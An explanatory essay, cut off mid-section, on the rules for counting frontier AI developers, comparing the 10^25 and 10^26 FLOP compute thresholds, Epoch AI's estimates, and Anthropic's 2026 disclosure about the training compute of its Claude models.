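# How to decide who counts as a frontier AI developer

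## What a count of frontier developers has to specify

A frontier AI developer is, loosely, an organisation that builds general-purpose AI models about as capable as the best in existence. Lawmakers use the category to decide whom their safety rules cover, and researchers use it to judge how concentrated the industry is. Both need to know how many such developers there are, and the number depends heavily on the rule used to count them.

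In mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, listed 33 models whose training it estimated at 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) or more. A FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication. Twelve organisations built these models. With a cut-off of 10^26 FLOP, only two organisations would remain, xAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic's inclusion depends on an estimate that Epoch AI labels speculative. The European Union's AI Act uses the lower cut-off and California law uses the higher one.

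### Models, developers and training compute

An AI model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, which the developer's training process adjusts until the model does well at some task. For a language model, the basic task is to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Companies often release many variants from the same training run, so anyone counting models has to decide when two releases count as one model. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts distinct training runs. Under that convention, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are one model, because the Chinese company DeepSeek produced R1 by training V3 further. The choice of convention usually makes little difference to a count of developers, since a company counts once however many variants it releases, but it matters when one organisation further trains another's model.

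*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) offers the natural definition of a frontier developer, which is any organisation that develops frontier models. This still leaves "frontier" to be defined. California's statute, reproduced on the California Department of Technology's website, is more specific about timing. It covers anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, and it counts the computing power the developer intends to use as well as the power already used. A company can therefore be a frontier developer under California law before it has released anything, and a database of publicly known models will miss it.

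Training compute is the number of operations used to train the final version of a model. It excludes abandoned experiments and the work of running the finished model for users. These exclusions are large, so training compute is a poor guide to how much hardware a developer has. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) assumes in its forecast of model numbers that only 40% of AI compute in 2025 and 2026 goes into training models for public release.

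The standard way to estimate it comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When a model processes one token, it performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then requires a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much again. Two operations plus four makes six per parameter per token, and so:

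training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in July 2024, makes a good worked example because Meta published both inputs. Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, reported 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The Llama Team gave the same figure, though perhaps only because Meta did the same multiplication. The figure is nearly four times the 10^25 threshold but well under half the 10^26 threshold, so whether Meta counts as a frontier developer depends on which threshold is used.

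The formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of text the model reads at once, but Kaplan and colleagues show that this is minor for models that are wide relative to that length. Mixture-of-experts models can cause a larger error because they use only some of their parameters to process each token. Estimates for these models should count only the active parameters, as *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, does in its own compute estimates. For example, if a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them per token and trains on 15 trillion tokens, the correct estimate is 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the 10^25 threshold. Using the full trillion would give 9 × 10^25 and wrongly add the developer to the list.

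If a developer doesn't publish parameters and tokens, an outsider can try to estimate training compute from the hardware instead. In the *Estimation* section of its documentation, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the utilisation rate, which is the share of peak speed that the chips actually sustain. For ImageGPT, an OpenAI model from 2020, it used 2,500 chip-days at 125 trillion operations per second and assumed 30% utilisation, which gives about 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Typical utilisation for large runs is between 30% and 50%, and assuming 50% would have raised the estimate by two-thirds. Because of this uncertainty, Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can.

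A count also has to specify which stages of training to include. Epoch AI records the compute for fine-tuning (later, usually smaller rounds of training that adapt a model) in a separate column. California's definition includes the compute for all the fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material changes that the developer makes after the initial training. The choice hardly mattered in 2023 because, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI* discussion paper, the initial stage took the vast majority of the compute. The two methods produce more divergent totals as a developer moves more work into later stages.

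### Why a verbal definition gives no number

That paper, written for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, contains probably the best-known definition of frontier AI. The definition covers general-purpose models that are very good at many kinds of work and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models".

This works as a description, but it's hard to use for counting developers. On a strict reading, only the best model and any that tie with it qualify. The plural "models" suggests a looser reading, in which a newcomer must be as good as the members of a leading group, but applying that test requires already knowing which models are in the group. The UK government gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples, but didn't specify how close to them a model must be to qualify. Its guidance for attendees, the *AI Safety Summit* introduction, acknowledged that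 work to identify the frontier was still under way.

Whether Llama 3.1 405B matched the most advanced models of July 2024 depends on how large a gap still counts as a match, which the UK wording doesn't specify. The Llama Team compared it with several rivals, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama scored 88.6 and Claude 88.0 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Llama trailed Claude by 3.7 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, and by 8.3 on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Someone who allows a gap of five points would call Meta a frontier developer based on the first two tests but not the third. The UK wording also leaves open which test to use and how to combine them, so two careful readers could disagree about Meta.

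Schuett collects several other definitions, but each has its own difficulty. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues set the bar at models "close to, or exceeding, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models", which is easier to meet but still leaves "close to" undefined. In the same year, Anderljung and colleagues tied the term to capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. This definition doesn't refer to the leading developer, so in principle every large developer could qualify, or none.

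Schuett's definition is nearly word for word the UK government's, and he suggests that a compute threshold could make it operational. He mentions 10^26 FLOP, which he notes was more than any existing model had used. That threshold would have given a count of zero at the time, while the UK government was naming products from three companies as examples. I'd put little weight on either zero or three as a count.

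### Four choices behind every count

A usable rule replaces "close to the most advanced" with a quantity and a cut-off. The quantity can be the compute that went into a model or the model's capability. Most people care about capability, but compute is easier to define. The two measures can give different answers because developers differ in algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability they get from a given amount of compute. The UK government cited research in which better algorithms roughly halved the compute needed for a given performance each year. A developer with good methods can therefore match the leader's score with a much smaller training run, and would count as frontier by capability but not by compute.

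A count by compute can partly depend on capability, because Epoch AI often infers training compute from benchmark scores when a company discloses too little for a direct estimate. Several Claude, Gemini and GPT models are on the list of 33 on that basis. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

A count also has to specify a cut-off, which can be fixed or relative to the leading models at the time. Epoch AI uses both kinds in its database, labelling models "large-scale" if they were trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, whatever the year, and "frontier" if they ranked in the top five by training compute on release. The choice greatly affects the trend. Kumar and Manning found about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. For models within a factor of ten of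 the largest training run, their median forecast stays at 14 to 16 a year throughout.

Part of that contrast comes from a further choice, between cumulative and active counts. The forecast of 103 to 306 includes every model that has ever passed the line, while the 14 to 16 are new models in a single year, so comparing them exaggerates the gap. This doesn't explain the whole difference, because Kumar and Manning also expect the yearly number of models above 10^25 FLOP to keep growing. A cumulative count of developers under a fixed threshold can never fall, because an organisation that trained one large model and then gave up still counts. An active count includes only developers that released a model meeting the rule within a stated recent period, such as the past year.

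Finally, a count has to specify whether it covers models or developers. Epoch AI's projections and Kumar and Manning's are both about models, so they don't forecast how many companies will be at the frontier. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the 33 models on the mid-2025 list, so the number of models could double without any new developer joining the list. Kumar and Manning offer one rough link between the two counts. If the largest training run of a year uses half of all the training compute that year, at most two developers can have done a run of that size, and if it uses 5%, at most twenty can have.

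The rules in the following sections use either fixed or relative cut-offs. The 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP thresholds are fixed cut-offs on an input, training compute. A limit on distance from the largest training run is a relative cut-off on the same input. A limit on distance from the best benchmark score is a relative cut-off on an output, with the gap measured in points. A limit on months behind the leader is also relative and usually applies to an output, with the gap measured in time. Each rule can produce a cumulative or an active count of either models or developers.

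### Three tests from California law

Which rule is best depends on what the count is for, but some rules are easier to live with than others. Section 22757.14 of California's Business and Professions Code gives a useful way to judge this. It instructs the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the legal definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". Among the factors that the California Department of Technology must weigh are three properties of a workable definition:

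- A developer can tell whether the definition covers it before it begins to train or deploy a model.
- The determination is simple.
- People outside the company can verify the result.

The statute treats these as aims and not as pass-or-fail conditions, so a rule can do well on one and badly on another.

If developers need to know in advance whether they will count, a threshold works better when it is based on quantities they control. Meta chose the size of Llama 3.1 405B and could plan its training data, so it could have calculated the training compute before training began. A relative threshold would also have required Meta to know what its rivals would train in the meantime, which it could not have known.

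The six-times formula is simple arithmetic, but agreeing on what goes into it is harder, as the treatment of fine-tuning shows.

Compute's greatest weakness as a criterion is that it is hard for outsiders to verify. Anyone can check the figure for Llama 3.1 405B from Meta's published numbers, but Anthropic's place above 10^26 FLOP rests on Claude Opus 4, for which Epoch AI gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The threshold falls in the middle of that range. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, point out that oversight of frontier AI often relies on what companies report about themselves, and propose that the firms that supply computing power act as a check. These suppliers already hold billing records and basic technical data, from which they could probably work out how much compute a customer's training run used. The proposal is weakest where a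 developer owns its data centres. Heim and colleagues would extend the same duties to that case, but the developer would then be keeping the records used to check it.

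## Counting developers above 10^25 FLOP

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. To count developers this way, someone has to find the models above this threshold and estimate each one's training compute. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33 models is probably the most thorough public attempt.

### How Epoch AI built the list

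Epoch AI first looked for models that might have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. It reviewed every recent release from seven companies known to have enough hardware for a training run of that size: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, NVIDIA and ByteDance. It looked more briefly at other organisations already in its database. To catch lesser-known developers, it searched the leaderboards of common benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) for any score that matched the weakest of three models known to be above 10^25 FLOP (the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra). For Chinese developers, it used two China-focused leaderboards and a lower threshold, checking every model that scored above those trained with just under 10^25 FLOP. It also checked the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

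This search works well for publicly tested language models. It could miss a company outside the seven that used 10^25 FLOP to train a mediocre model, since poor scores wouldn't attract attention. Having the hardware also isn't enough to put a company on the list, since Microsoft was one of the seven but none of the 33 models is Microsoft's.

Epoch AI then estimated each candidate's compute. Where developers published parameters and tokens, or chips and training time, it used the methods described earlier. Sometimes it had to use other information. For Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, it combined the known cost of training with a cloud provider's prices for chips. For Grok-3, it used the training time on a cluster of 100,000 chips and xAI's statement that the model took about 15 times as much compute as Grok-2.

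When a developer discloses too little even for that, Epoch AI estimates the model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known. It then uses the curve to find the compute that corresponds to the model's score. The final estimate is the median across all available benchmarks.

The method overstates the compute of new models when its curve is based on old ones, because better algorithms let a new model score higher than an old one with the same compute. Epoch AI reduces this problem by using only reference models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It gave no benchmark-based figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro because that model came out too late for the curves to be reliable. It also doesn't apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do a lot of extra computation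 while answering.

When Epoch AI tested the method, the average error was 2.2 times, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. For a count, the size of an error matters less than whether it moves a model across the threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under the threshold, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25. It gave 2.0 × 10^25 for a mid-sized Llama 3 model that actually took 6.3 × 10^24. Without published training details, Epoch AI might well have listed both models, and Alibaba would have become a thirteenth developer. The method correctly put Llama 3.1 405B, the only test model above the threshold, above it. These are only a handful of cases, but they suggest that the method is more likely to add a developer wrongly than to miss one.

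Video models are even harder to assess because they have no standard benchmarks. Epoch AI compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP to train. Users preferred OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 to Movie Gen, and both companies had plenty of hardware, so Epoch AI put both models on the list. I wouldn't rely much on that inference, but it doesn't change the count of developers, because OpenAI and Google already qualify through their language models.

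### From 33 models to twelve developers

Epoch AI labels each estimate by precision. Nine of the 33 are high-precision, 14 are low-precision and ten are speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no figure, only an argument that the model must be above 10^25 FLOP. Another 22 models are probably below that threshold, but Epoch AI couldn't confidently rule them out.

The table shows the largest training run for each of the twelve developers, among the models with a figure.

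| Developer | Largest run on the list | Training compute (FLOP) | Precision label |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low |
| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth (still in training) | 5.2 × 10^25 | High |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | Low |
| Zhipu | GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 | Low |
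| ByteDance | Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10^25 | High |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | High |
| Aramco | Metabrain AI | 1.1 × 10^25 | Low |
| Huawei | Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 | High |
| Inflection | Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | High |

Raising the threshold to 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP would reduce the count from twelve developers to seven: xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, Zhipu and ByteDance. Mistral would fall just short. The count is therefore sensitive to the exact threshold, which lawmakers presumably chose because it is a round number.

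This tests how many developers are just above the line. It isn't a margin of error on the count, because some of the five have solid figures. NVIDIA published 340 billion parameters and 9 trillion tokens for Nemotron-4 340B, and the six-times formula gives 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The true figure is very unlikely to be below 10^25.

The worst-documented developers are mostly well-known ones. Counting only organisations with at least one high-precision entry would again leave seven, but they would be ByteDance, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, NVIDIA, xAI and Zhipu. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would drop out because they disclose so little. A count of frontier developers without those three would not be usable, so the count has to include rough estimates.

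A rough estimate matters less when a developer has several large models. *Compute-intensive models*, the table of Epoch AI's underlying records, gives GPT-4 a 90% range of 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so GPT-4 may have been below 10^25. But OpenAI has eight models on the list and would drop out only if all eight were below 10^25. Some of those estimates use the same method, so they could be wrong together, but I still consider OpenAI's place safe.

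The evidence for counting ByteDance and Zhipu is weaker than their labels suggest. Doubao-pro is labeled "high-precision" on the list but "Speculative" in the underlying records. The figure of 500 billion parameters comes from a post on Xueqiu, a Chinese website for investors. Epoch AI based the number of tokens on a claim that ByteDance had collected about 500 terabytes of data and used a tenth of it, and converted those 50 terabytes into 8.35 trillion tokens. The arithmetic is correct, but both inputs could easily be wrong.

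The Chinese company Zhipu reported training GLM-4 on ten trillion tokens but didn't publish the number of parameters. Epoch AI used a guess of 200 billion from outside the company, which gives 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. With 160 billion parameters, the estimate would be 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. Zhipu would then qualify only through GLM-4-Plus, whose compute Epoch AI inferred from benchmark scores.

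Inflection reported using 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2. Epoch AI counts models with "at least" 10^25, while the Act requires more than that. If the rounded figure is taken literally, Inflection is on Epoch AI's list but outside the legal presumption, and the count is eleven. Inflection-2.5 doesn't settle whether the company passed the legal threshold. Inflection reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute for that model, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI raised this to 1.0 × 10^25 on the assumption that Inflection-2.5, which outperformed Inflection-2, had used at least as much compute. Inflection stays in a cumulative count even though it later stopped competing to build the largest models.

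The count could also be too low. One of the 22 models that Epoch AI couldn't rule out is Kling, a video generator from Kuaishou, a Chinese company that isn't among the twelve developers counted.

Epoch AI hasn't published a newer list. In late November 2026 the list still had 33 models, although Epoch AI was updating its main database that month. The count of twelve developers is therefore for mid-2025. The cumulative number today is very likely higher, and it can't be lower unless Epoch AI revises its old estimates.

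### Why a fixed line admits more developers each year

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its estimated training compute was 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the 10^25 threshold was about half the size of the largest known training run. By the end of that year, the largest run was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the threshold was a fifth of it. By mid-2025, the largest was Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and a developer could qualify with a run about 1/46 that size.

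Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. At that rate, a threshold that starts at a fifth of the largest run's compute would fall to a twenty-fifth of the largest run's compute after one year and less than a hundredth after two.

Growth at the top doesn't by itself bring anyone else over the line. For that, the developers behind the leader have to reach 10^25 FLOP too, and this becomes easier as hardware improves. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple model that helps to separate the causes. It has two steps:

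compute = hardware price performance applied to the money invested

performance = algorithmic efficiency applied to the compute

A fixed compute threshold sets the amount of compute, but not the investment needed to reach it or the performance that results. Better hardware lowers the investment, so more developers can reach the threshold. Better algorithms raise the performance a developer gets from 10^25 operations without making those operations cheaper.

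Pilz and colleagues cite research in which the price performance of machine learning chips doubled about every two years, so the cost of 10^25 FLOP should halve about as often. That decline is gradual, but many companies could already afford the starting price. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) puts the cost of 10^23 FLOP at hundreds of thousands of dollars, based on cloud prices from December 2023. Scaling that figure proportionally gives tens of millions of dollars for 10^25 FLOP. This roughly fits a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train", since Epoch AI estimates that model's compute at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

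Tens of millions of dollars is an ordinary research budget for a large company. Aramco, the Saudi oil company, is on the list alongside OpenAI, though few people would call it a frontier AI developer.

Training compute has grown more because of higher spending than because of cheaper chips, at least for the largest runs. According to Epoch AI, the cost of the hardware for the largest training run has grown about threefold a year. Price performance that doubles every two years adds a factor of about 1.4 a year, so together they multiply compute by a little over four a year. Longer training runs account for some of the remaining growth. Companies further down have not raised their spending as fast, according to Pilz and colleagues, but they don't need to, because the 10^25 FLOP threshold is fixed and reaching it keeps getting cheaper.

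According to Epoch AI's records, OpenAI crossed 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, Google in December, and Zhipu, Anthropic, NVIDIA, Meta, Mistral, xAI and ByteDance during 2024. Rahman and colleagues found that at lower thresholds too, once one model had reached a given amount of compute, others followed at an increasing rate. The number of models above 10^22 FLOP, for instance, grew from a handful in 2020 to hundreds by early 2024. They concluded that thresholds may need to rise over time to keep the focus on the most capable models. Kumar and Manning's forecast for 2028 extends the same trend.

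The number of developers above a fixed line can grow for years while the gap between first place and tenth stays the same or widens, so a rising count does not show that the leaders are losing their advantage. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, in which reaching a given performance gets cheaper, from a performance effect, in which a given investment buys more performance. The access effect lets new developers in at the bottom, but the performance effect helps everyone, including the companies with the most money, which can then build something better. Pilz and colleagues allow for one exception. If a task has a performance ceiling, as recognising handwritten digits does, leaders near the ceiling gain little from further investment and others catch up.

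### What 10^25 FLOP buys

Because algorithms improve, a developer that used 10^25 FLOP to train a model in 2025 probably has a much more capable model than one that used the same amount in 2023. Inflection-2, from 2023, and Huawei's Pangu Ultra, from 2025, have nearly the same training compute in the table above, and the rule treats them the same.

How large the difference is depends on the speed of algorithmic progress, and the estimates are rough. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined the results of many benchmarks into one capability score for each model. They then assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

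capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, Ho and colleagues used three families of Llama models. Within each family Meta had used the same training recipe and varied the scale, so differences in score should reflect compute alone. The average value of k was 0.168. With k fixed, they could work out b for other models, and among models at the frontier of capability it rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly saving in compute is then:

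e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold every year, much faster than the twofold rate in research the UK government cited in 2023.

At a sixfold annual rate, training becomes 36 times more efficient in two years. A training run of 10^25 FLOP in March 2025 would therefore match one of 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP that used the methods of March 2023. A developer in March 2025 could match GPT-4, the first model to cross the threshold, with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about a seventeenth of the threshold, so the developer would not count on the basis of that model.

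These figures shouldn't carry much weight individually. Ho and colleagues' estimates range from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement each year, mostly because k is so uncertain. The yearly gain is about fivefold for the first Llama family, fourfold for the second and twentyfold for Llama 3.1. They were more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out. Their formula also assumes that progress is equally fast at every scale, which they didn't have enough data to check.

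The compute needed to reach a given capability is falling, though how fast is much less certain. DeepSeek-V2, for example, took 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but Epoch AI's benchmark method estimated 4.6 × 10^24 because the model scored like one with several times its compute. A count of developers above 10^25 FLOP therefore leaves out efficient developers with smaller runs, and understates how many can build something as capable as the frontier models of 2023. It also overstates the number at the current frontier, because it includes developers a long way behind the leader.

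### What the database misses

Many counts, including Kumar and Manning's, draw on a subset of Epoch AI's database that covers "notable" models. The criteria in Epoch AI's *Inclusion* documentation admit a model if it meets any one of several conditions:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
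- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance to date on a recognised benchmark or a comparable task
- historical significance
- similar importance in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff

These criteria have changed since April 2025, when Kumar and Manning described a citation requirement of 1,000 and a flat cost requirement of $1 million. Citations matter little for a new commercial model, which usually qualifies in some other way. The 1% condition could matter more, because it ties the cost requirement to the leader. If cost is proportional to compute, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about 2% as much as one of 5 × 10^26, so it still qualifies. Once someone trains a model with more than 10^27 FLOP, a model at the EU's threshold would no longer be notable on cost alone. A researcher using the notable subset to count developers above a fixed compute threshold would then start to miss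 some of the smaller ones.

Epoch AI's list of 33 comes from the wider database, so it doesn't depend directly on these criteria. But the criteria have a large effect further from the frontier. In 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 of them were notable. As the frontier moves further past 10^25 FLOP, there will be many obscure models above that threshold that nobody has catalogued, as there are above 10^23 today.

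Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent models to its data within days of release, but less prominent ones can take months. Developers whose inclusion is in doubt tend to be less prominent, so a count for the past few months is likely to be too low. Rahman and colleagues noted that developers may also train large models in secret, and had no estimate of how many had done so.

Missing disclosures are probably the biggest problem. Epoch AI recorded 70 notable base models from 2023 but had training compute for only 44 of them. Figures are missing even for leading models. Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models lists no training compute for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run, barely larger than Grok-3 from February 2025. Growth in the largest training runs may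 have slowed, or companies may have stopped publishing enough for anyone to tell.

The missing figure doesn't change the count for OpenAI, which qualified in 2023. It matters when a company releases its first large model without technical details, because Epoch AI would have to infer the compute from benchmark scores. The faster algorithms improve, the more likely that method is to wrongly place a small, efficient training run above 10^25 FLOP.

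## Counting developers above 10^26 FLOP

Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP cuts Epoch AI's mid-2025 list from twelve developers to two. xAI qualifies with Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26.

xAI's place is secure. Epoch AI puts Grok-2 at 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and xAI's multiple of 15 gives 4.5 × 10^26 for Grok-3. That figure would have to be more than four times too high for Grok-3 to fall below the line.

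Anthropic is roughly as likely as not to have passed 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI had no parameter count, token count or hardware details for Claude Opus 4, so it started from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it put at 1 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP. It supposed that the next generation might be bigger, and reasoned that Opus 4, the larger model of that generation, probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. It added that Opus 4 could be comparable in scale to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, but this doesn't settle much, because its estimates for those two models differ by a factor of seven and fall on opposite sides of 10^26.

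The list also doesn't rule out OpenAI and Google. All eight entries without a figure are models from those two companies, and an argument that a model used more than 10^25 FLOP doesn't establish whether it used more than 10^26. OpenAI's largest figure is a low-precision estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5. If that is too low by a factor of 1.6, OpenAI qualifies too. The count of two therefore includes only developers with an estimate above 10^26 FLOP, and the true number in mid-2025 could easily have been anywhere from one to four.

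There is no newer published count. Epoch AI's later records add Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but xAI already qualified, so the documented total was still two developers in late 2026.

That total looks low compared with the count for 10^25. At least nine developers had crossed 10^25 by the end of 2024, 21 months after GPT-4 became the first model above it. Grok-3 became the first model above 10^26 in February 2025, but 21 months later, in November 2026, only one developer had clearly crossed that threshold, with one other case in doubt. Secrecy probably explains part of the difference. Leading developers may also have needed less compute than outsiders assumed. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that this was true of its own models.

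### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the article on 4 December in reply to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki had published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and had proposed that companies use it to set limits on themselves.

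Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the same point on social media that day. He and Jared Kaplan also co-wrote the 2020 scaling paper behind the six-times formula. McCandlish then clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. California's definition also counts those stages, so if Anthropic's figure had excluded them, a model could have been under 10^26 by Anthropic's count and over it by the state's.

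Kaplan attributes recent gains in capability more to better algorithms than to larger training runs. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the article, he also wrote that as AI makes research more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because running experiments and producing synthetic training data use a lot of it.

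By 2026, at least one leading model had been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, so using this threshold to identify the most capable models will miss some of them.

The disclosure also casts doubt on published lists, because an estimate that is too high can wrongly put a model above a threshold. Kaplan didn't say how far off the public estimates were. If they were too high by a factor of 2.2, the average error of Epoch AI's benchmark-based method, the corrected figure would be 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude Opus 4 and 1.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic would then drop out of the mid-2025 count at 10^26 but stay in the count at 10^25.

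Kaplan's statement is only indirect evidence against Epoch AI's entry for Opus 4, because it covers models released in 2026 and Opus 4 was released in 2025. If most of Anthropic's later and better models stayed under 10^26 FLOP, Opus 4 probably did too, though it could be an exception if it was unusually large. Among developers with estimates, the most likely count for mid-2025 is now one.

A developer counts if any of its models qualifies, and Kaplan's claim was only about most of Anthropic's models, so it doesn't show that Anthropic is below the line today. The wording suggests that at least one released model was above the threshold. If every Claude model of 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, Anthropic would have had good reason to say "all", which would have made its point about regulation more forcefully than "most". The claim also leaves out Anthropic's unreleased models, which California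 law can cover before anyone outside the company has seen them.

### Guesses about which Claude models are above the line

Anthropic didn't say which of its models used more than 10^26 FLOP. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong user who writes about training compute, offered guesses in a reply to backslashN. He thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than that, and that Claude Opus 5.5 probably did too. He thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, used less. If he is right about either Mythos or Fable, Anthropic counts as a developer above 10^26 FLOP.

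These are guesses, and Nesov had just had to revise an earlier one. He had previously estimated that the Opus 4 series took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, working partly from what Anthropic charges for using the models and what profit it makes on them. Prices and profit margins suggest how much each token costs to produce, and this cost depends on how many parameters the model uses per token. He then assumed a ratio of training tokens to parameters. After the disclosure he lowered both numbers. The six-times formula shows how much difference that makes:

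| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

The revised model is only about a third smaller, but its compute is four times lower, because Nesov halved the number of training tokens per parameter and a smaller model has fewer parameters to multiply that by. Both estimates were reasonable given the public evidence, but they put the Opus 4 series on opposite sides of 10^26 FLOP. Outsiders who have to infer a model's size from its price can't reliably tell whether its training compute exceeded a threshold.

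Nesov revised his estimate partly because of the number format. Chips can do arithmetic on 16-bit numbers or, faster and less precisely, on 8-bit numbers. He had assumed 8-bit training on about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and now guesses 16-bit training on the equivalent of about 25,000. Half the chips at half the speed gives a quarter of the operations. A plain count of operations doesn't distinguish between the formats, so a developer can cross a threshold by switching to 8-bit numbers, without adding hardware. Nesov puts 8-bit arithmetic at 4.4 times the speed of 16-bit on Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, so a run that would have reached 4 × 10^25 FLOP with 16-bit numbers could reach 1.8 × 10^26 with 8-bit numbers in the same time.

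He also thinks Opus 4.8 may have been trained partly on the output of a larger Mythos model, a technique called distillation. In that case, a model below 10^26 FLOP would get some of its ability from a training run that may have exceeded that threshold. Counting developers handles this case better than counting models, as long as the same company trained both models.

Nesov uses a figure of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0. He guesses that methods that became available in 2026 would cut the compute needed for a comparable model to a third, or about 10^26 FLOP. If he is right, a newcomer using those methods could match one of the best models of mid-2026 with a training run at about the threshold.

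### The dispute over where the line belongs

By the time of the disclosure, Anthropic was already in a public argument about moving the line. In June 2026 it had published a proposal for federal legislation, the Advanced AI Framework. Under its terms, Anthropic (2026) would regulate a developer that meets two conditions:

- It develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

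A companion page, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, confirms that the rules "should apply only" where both the compute condition and the size condition hold. The argument that followed depends on the size condition, which is easy to overlook.

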